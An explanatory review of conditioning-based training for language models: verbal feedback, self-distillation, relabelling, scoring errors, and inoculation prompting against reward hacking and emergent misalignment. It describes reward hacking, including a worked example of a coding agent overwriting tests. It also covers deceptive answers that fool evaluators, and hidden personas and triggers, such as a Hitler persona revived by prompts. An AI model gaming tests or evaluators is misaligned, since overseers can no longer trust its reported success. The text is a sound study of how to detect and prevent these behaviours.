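In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use critiques of individual answers, as in the example of the sum, to train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. The loss and the ideal model are the same as in return-conditioning, except that a comment replaces the return, so asking for praise favours answers that would probably earn it. They show that the ideal model, when asked for praise, is also the solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability of earning that praise and the temperature is 1.

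They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model writes eight answers to each question. The program picks one correct and one incorrect answer, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, comments on both.
2. The model trains on these pairs. Special tokens mark the comment, which comes before the question.
3. In the second stage, the program draws a favourable comment from a pool and asks the model for answers that would earn it.
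4. GPT-5-nano comments on the new answers, and the model trains on them with the comments they actually received. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

Step 4 relabels examples in the same way as Online Decision Transformer. If the model is asked for an answer that would earn praise but gives a bad one, that answer becomes an example of one that earns criticism.

The main baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The rewards were numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano model.

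| Training | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered cloning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditioned, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered cloning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditioned, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After both stages, the method performed about as well as the best version of GRPO. It still consists of imitation followed by a request, but on mathematics nearly all the gain came from collecting new answers. After one round on a fixed dataset, it did slightly worse than imitating the correct answers.

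The method is only partly free of scalar rewards, despite the paper's title. The loss contains no score, but the program used correctness to choose the training pairs and numerical scores to build the pool of favourable comments.

The trained model responds to the content of a comment. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the first-stage model solved 68.5% when asked for wholly favourable feedback and 17.1% when asked for wholly unfavourable feedback. With the comment "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% with plain praise. But only 54% of the answers were correct, even though the comment begins with "Correct". A user therefore can't assume that each part of a comment affects the answers independently.

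### What words carry, and what to ask for

Very different answers can get the same score. Luo and colleagues give the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typing errors, which might both get 0.8. An answer of 75 would score zero, like any other wrong total, whereas the critique identifies the missing carry. Scores also mean different things on different tasks, since full marks are much easier to get on an easy sum than on a hard program.

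The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a spectrum from training on full critiques to reducing them to a single number. It warns that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

Choosing which feedback to request is also harder than choosing a target score. "You carried correctly" is suitable praise for an addition but makes no sense for a poem or a legal summary. General praise such as "correct and clear" suits many tasks, but conditioning on it achieves little more than conditioning on a "good" token. Specific praise uses more of what the model has learned, but the user has to know what a good answer would contain. In the extreme case, to request "Correct, the answer is 125", the user must already have done the sum.

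Praise that suits one task can harm another. Brevity is a reasonable request for a summary, but a model may need long working to solve a hard mathematics problem. Luo and colleagues found that when the pool of favourable comments included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter over successive rounds and training became unstable. They suggest that short answers earned praise for brevity, and training on those pairs of answers and comments made the next answers shorter still. Removing comments about length reversed the trend.

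Casual comments can still be useful. In a smaller version of the experiment, a model trained on comments in the style of an ordinary user averaged 32.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 35.3% for one trained on comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

### Self-distillation: removing the request

With self-distillation, users don't have to choose praise to include with their question. During training, the model uses feedback on an attempt to do better. The same model then learns to produce the better behaviour from the question alone.

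The two methods also use the comment differently. A feedback-conditional policy given the comment about the missing carry should answer 75, because the comment describes the answer it is about to write. In self-distillation, the comment describes an earlier attempt, so the model should now answer 85. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between feedback as a goal chosen in hindsight and feedback as a step in a conversation in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

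Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second attempt. Their method, SDPO, has the model reread its original answer $y$ to a question $x$ with the feedback $f$ in view, and minimizes

$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The model without feedback is the student, and the model with feedback is the teacher. Each update directly changes only the student, but the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, so it also improves over time.

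Hübotter and colleagues show that their loss acts like reinforcement learning in which a token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose that for the first digit of the model's 75, the student gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The advantage is then about −2.5 for the 7 and 1.1 for the 8. GRPO would give every token of the wrong answer, including the correct 5, the same negative advantage.

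This is still imitation, but the model imitates its own better-informed predictions instead of recorded behaviour, and there is no target label at test time. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's own correct answers | 42.7% |
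| SDPO | 48.8% |

The feedback shown to the teacher included any error messages and, if the model had solved the problem in another attempt, that solution. In a shorter run, error messages and other program output alone gave 39.9%, the model's own solutions alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. The gain over GRPO therefore depended on combining them. The gain was also small for weak models, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model SDPO did worse than GRPO, probably because a weak model can't make good use of feedback.

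Song and colleagues have the model write a second attempt after reading a critique, then train it to produce that attempt from the original question. They weight each second attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of first attempts succeed and all second attempts do, each second attempt gets a weight of 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts instead would give each a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. The method is advantage-weighted imitation within reinforcement learning, so it still uses a scalar reward. A second method uses ordinary reinforcement learning and also trains the model to predict the critique.

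The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table's column for GRPO with critiques gives results for training on both attempts without the extra imitation step. All scores are for first attempts without feedback.

| Task | No training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
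| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Merely showing the model critiques during reinforcement learning did little to improve its first attempts on these tasks. Learning from the critiques made a large difference on puzzles but a small one on mathematics. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, which is direct evidence that the extra words help. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters, so some of the improvement over GRPO may reflect knowledge transferred from a much larger model.

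Training a model to predict critiques works only in some settings. When Luo and colleagues used it as the sole training method, with their brief comments, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues added it to reinforcement learning while still rewarding correct answers. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also keeps the reward, using GRPO to train on both the model's draft and its revision after feedback.

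### Doubts about self-distillation

Later tests have been less favourable to self-distillation without a reward. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined SDPO and a related method on code, science, tool use and mathematics, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Most of the gains came from overfitting or from the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had. The training updates were also only weakly aligned with updates that would raise expected reward. These results are evidence against using SDPO as a general replacement for reinforcement learning on scores, but the paper did not directly test Song and colleagues' method, which weights its examples by reward.

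One likely cause is that the teacher has too much information. If the critique of the sum includes the correct total, the teacher can favour the 8 without carrying anything, and the student may learn the answer to that sum instead of how to add. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this leakage of privileged information, meaning information the student won't have at test time.

The teacher may also discourage useful searching. Hübotter and colleagues found that GRPO's long answers often repeated calculations and contained fillers such as "Hmm" and "Wait", so they present shorter answers as a benefit. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that in models that reason at length, token-by-token feedback from an informed teacher can suppress the points where the model would consider an alternative. The student may need to consider alternatives that a teacher with access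 to the solution does not. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the work on mathematics and identify this narrowing of reasoning paths as the main failure of the approach. They suggest adjusting which tokens receive the teacher's signal, what information the teacher is given and how its influence changes during training.

### Relabelling what an agent did

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps, for example by searching websites or running programs. Suppose an agent is asked to find a hotel in Lisbon with a pool for under 100 euros, and returns one for 90 euros without a pool. The run failed at that task, but it is a successful demonstration of finding a hotel in Lisbon for under 100 euros.

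*AgentHER* (2026) automates this relabelling for collections of failed runs. A new instruction is valid only if the agent's recorded observations support every factual claim in it and two separate language models are both confident that the run fulfils it. The program rejects a run if it finds no valid instruction. The accepted pairs of runs and instructions serve as demonstrations, so the agent still learns by imitation and is then given a request, but the request is an ordinary instruction instead of praise. As in goal-conditioned supervised learning, the training doesn't favour efficient routes, so an agent could learn to check for pools even when the instruction doesn't mention one.

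Other recent methods use relabelled attempts to support reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target in an arithmetic problem to the result that the model reached. For example, a model asked to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 might write 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, which is a correct solution if the target is 22. The method then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on both the relabelled attempts and the successful ones. The relabelling has to change the right part of the problem. Suppose a model asked to add 47 and 38 forgets the carry and answers 75. Changing the problem to 47 + 28 makes the answer correct, but the working is still wrong because it adds 4 + 3 and omits the carry.

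*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to robots that follow written instructions. When a robot can't yet do a task, the method relabels its failed attempts with tasks that those attempts did accomplish. It relies on progress at these tasks carrying over to the original one.

Relabelling can also help without any training. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) turns agents' runs into written advice that the agents can consult later. A failed run produces notes on what went wrong. The same run is then relabelled with a task that it did fulfil, which produces notes on what to do. Relabelling raised the share of successful runs among those used to write the advice from about half to two-thirds, and improved success rates on every benchmark tested.

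With self-distillation, a model can learn from an agent's failures without changing the goal. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), the teacher is given the original task and what happened after each recorded action, then reassesses the action. The student is trained on that assessment without being given the consequence. In the hotel example, the teacher could mark down the step where the agent chose a hotel without a pool.

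## When the score itself is wrong

A model conditioned on high scores also imitates outputs that were scored too highly by mistake. If a reward model gives high scores to confident answers whether or not they are true, conditioning on the top score produces confident falsehoods along with correct answers. The damage depends on how the scoring errors are distributed and how strongly the conditioning selects for them.

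### How much of a high score is error

Suppose an answer's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because value and error have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. With other variances,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

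If the error variance were 9, the same answer would be worth only 0.4.

Asking for a score of 4 still helps, since the average answer is worth 0. Asking for higher scores would help more, but examples with those scores soon run out. About one answer in 430 scores 4 or more, and about one in 130 million scores 8 or more.

The developer may not notice the gap between score and value. If the error comes from something in the answer, such as a confident tone, the model's new answers will also score 4 but be worth only 2. If the error came from a rater's momentary slip, which is a form of luck, the new answers will average only 2 when rated.

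Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, are worse. The last column below uses errors with density $2/(\pi(1+e^2)^2)$, which also have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score requested | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
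| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.54 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best score to request is about 3. Requesting a much higher score makes the answers worse, because a huge error is more common than an exceptional answer. A score of 8 is about 200 times as likely to come from a worthless answer with an error of 8 as from an answer with a value of 4 and an error of 4. Normal errors have the opposite effect, and a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a worthless answer with an error of 4.

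### Staying near the data

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a way to limit such damage. A quantilizer ranks the actions of some trusted base policy by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

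If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million attempts and $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the highest-scoring action even if the base policy almost never would.

Ideal filtered cloning of the top 1% is a quantilizer, provided the score depends only on the behaviour. Requesting a single label gives a similar guarantee, with the label's frequency in place of $q$. But the guarantee is useful only if the harmful behaviour is rare in the data. If one attempt in 200 deceives the evaluator and gets a top-1% score, half of the selected attempts are deceptive.

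Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection becomes stronger. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized text against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling they fitted the curve

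$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which peaks at $d = a/2b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Best-of-$n$ sampling only selects among the original model's own answers, much as a request for a rare high score does. Its KL divergence for 1,000 samples is at most about 5.9 nats, compared with 6.9 for a request that one answer in 1,000 satisfies. Conditioning can therefore probably overoptimize too, although this experiment didn't test it directly.

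A newer result suggests that other things matter besides distance from the original outputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Its method applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt tokens, leaving its responses free to change. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, whereas with standard training it reached up to 100%. Accuracy on the real task was as good or better.

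### How the limit disappears

Repeated rounds of retraining remove most of the protection. Suppose a coding agent makes an honest attempt 99% of the time, and half of those attempts pass the tests. The other 1% of the time, it overwrites the tests and always passes. The developer asks the agent for a pass, collects the new attempts, retrains the agent on them and repeats the process.

| Rounds | Share that overwrites the tests | Tests passed | Problems really solved |
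|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 24% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 95.6% | 4.4% |

One round can at most double the share of any behaviour, because about half of all attempts pass. But each round starts from the output of the last one, so after ten rounds cheating is 91 times as common as at the start. The measured success rate rises throughout. Repeating the cycle corrects for luck, but it doesn't remove an action that reliably exploits the evaluator, because that action succeeds every time.

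For a single decision like this one, guidance with an exponent of 10 gives the same policy as ten rounds, but nobody collects the attempts that might reveal the problem. Setting a target score above those in the data adds the risk of extrapolation. If the highest-scoring answers in the log tend to be longer and more flattering, a network may produce answers that are even longer and more flattering than those.

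### Decision Transformer and pessimism

Conservative Q-learning deliberately keeps its value estimates low, a precaution known as pessimism. Decision Transformer did well without this precaution, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that it doesn't need pessimism because it doesn't optimize a learned function.

This is plausible for actions that nobody took, because an imitator has no examples of them to copy, but the argument doesn't cover actions in the data that were labelled wrongly. Chen and colleagues' rewards came from simulators and were correct by definition, so their experiments couldn't test the effect of wrong labels. They do warn that malicious reward design could lead to unintended behaviour, because the model acts by conditioning on desired returns.

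When a learned reward model labels a fixed log, it scores each recorded attempt once, and training doesn't search for new inputs that the reward model overrates. Asking for the top label still selects for recorded attempts that it overrated, as in the noisy-score example. If the sequence model then writes new answers under that request and trains on them once the reward model has scored them, as in Quark, the whole process optimizes a learned function, even though each step is imitation.

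A developer can make the labels more pessimistic by reducing high scores more when they are less reliable. Suppose one answer scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 5 with an error variance of 9. If errors and true values are normally distributed, and true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the answers' expected true values are 2 and 0.5. Using these values as labels reverses the answers' ranking. This method requires knowing which scores are unreliable, which is hard if the answers a reward model scores too highly also resemble its training data.

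### Conditioning as a route to alignment

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world and argue that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. They think a model that really pursues prediction is easier to train than one that pursues a more complicated goal.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly worry that the model may predict the output of another AI system. Suppose one text in 1,000 comes from a malign AI, and such an AI is 100 times as likely as a person to write something with an extremely high score. A text with that score then has about a 9% chance of coming from a malign AI. This probability can rise as the requested text becomes more exceptional, so they suggest conditions that make a human author more likely. They recommend the approach only up to slightly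 superhuman abilities.

Korbak also describes alignment as conditioning, in his case on evidence about human preferences. His thesis defines alignment as specifying an objective that represents what the designers intend. By that definition, conditioning on a wrong evaluator's scores doesn't solve alignment, because those scores are the specification. Korbak presents conditioning methods as complementary to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more modest claim than Hubinger and colleagues make.

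*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make weak evaluators useful by including a label for the evaluation in the model's input. The model is meant to learn how behaviour varies with the label and then generalize to stronger oversight. This effectively means conditioning on a label beyond the range of the training data, so it relies on the network extrapolating in the intended direction. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

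These proposals also assume that a network conditions on what a label means. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to use fish as a label for bad behaviour, although nobody had written one.

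### Bad behaviour under the bad label

A model trained on labelled bad examples can reproduce them on request. Its output can then be worse than the original data, as it was in the three-action example when the requested score was zero.

Some evidence suggests this drawback is acceptable. Korbak and colleagues' label-trained models resisted hostile prompts better than ordinary ones, and Maini and colleagues found that filtering out too much harmful text could leave a model less safe. Developers can also stop users from entering the bad token.

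However, the behaviour may also appear without the token it was trained with. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) attached unsafe training data to a special "quarantine" token, which appeared in several differently worded system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). Every prompt tested that contained the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

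### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses such labels to keep a behaviour out of a model's ordinary answers. During training, the developer includes in the prompt a request for the unwanted behaviour that the examples contain, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 under the same main title.

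Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned small open models on four kinds of flawed data:

| Flaw in the training examples | Request added during training | Result without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the visible test | Write code that works only on the given test | Less hacking and more correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Rate reviews that mention ambiance higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
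| The model always agrees with the user's solution to a maths problem | Behave as if the solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment |

In the first setting, every training example was a hack. With two of the four prompts, the model still solved more problems after training than before, presumably because it learned to write valid code and follow instructions.

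Wichers and colleagues found that requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, except for one model that followed none of the requests. Wording also mattered. The request "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English and often still used capitals. They also trained it on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced misalignment outside the training task, though the models still showed the narrow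 behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. If a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.01, its loss on that answer is 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, so there is little left to learn. In support of this, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

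Unlike conditional training, inoculation does not require anyone to sort the examples into good and bad, but the developer must know in advance what the bad behaviour is. Wichers and colleagues report that protection may weaken with longer training, and that two of their six inoculated models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

### Recontextualization and reinforcement learning

In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it (Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*). Unlike hindsight relabelling, this makes the prompt more permissive whatever the model did, so the model learns to associate any cheating that the evaluator rewards with permission to cheat. Tan and colleagues describe the method as effective against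 specification gaming, which means exploiting a flawed objective.

The results for reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the training prompt included the inoculation, and almost never when it was removed. Africa and Holmes cite another 2026 study in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking. They also note that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

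Mallen notes on the Alignment Forum that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for fine-tuning. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt has already helped cause them. When a model is fine-tuned on answers it didn't write, a general prompt may not make a particular trick any less surprising.

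Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 21.6% of responses. Training on its own answers instead lowered this to 11.6%, and similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. But one of the other models they tried did not improve substantially when trained on its own answers.

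### Triggers that remain

Inoculation often leaves a behaviour in place but makes it depend on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while uninoculated models did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. When the models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, only wording very close to that prompt triggered the persona.

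*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly were those that brought the network's internal activity closest to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity in activity predicted a prompt's strength better than the similarity between the two prompts' texts did.

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, object that training under any fixed prompt can make everything the model learns depend on that prompt, including good behaviour. Removing the prompt then weakens all of this, which looks like successful inoculation. This probably explains some of the reported effect, but not all. Irrelevant prompts worked much worse in Wichers and colleagues' coding experiments, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*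 found a benefit beyond that of placebo prompts. In its three models, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test so that models couldn't take shortcuts. On the new test, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, which a useful answer has to do.

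### Narrowing access to the behaviour

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) put clean examples of good behaviour under varied ordinary prompts and keep the inoculation prompt for the rest. The clean examples are 5% of the data, repeated until they fill a quarter of the training positions. In all six set-ups, this substantially reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts compared with plain inoculation, though the model still misbehaved when explicitly asked to. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones did much more harm than the reverse, so it is best to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

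Africa and Holmes tried to make that request impossible to type. They trained a new token to stand for the bad behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before release. On one model trained with reckless sports advice, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% of the time after Africa and Holmes's. None of 21 typed prompts raised dangerous sports or finance advice substantially above the original model's level. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the desired behaviour.

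The bad behaviour is still in the network. An attacker with access to the model's weights can search for a string of text that has the same effect as the missing token. On the sports task, this search worked nearly as well as it did against an English inoculation prompt on one model, about half as well on another, and not at all on the third. Africa and Holmes also tested a method that puts the bad behaviour into separate parameters and then deletes them. Less of the bad behaviour leaked, but two of the three models also kept less of what the developers wanted them to learn.
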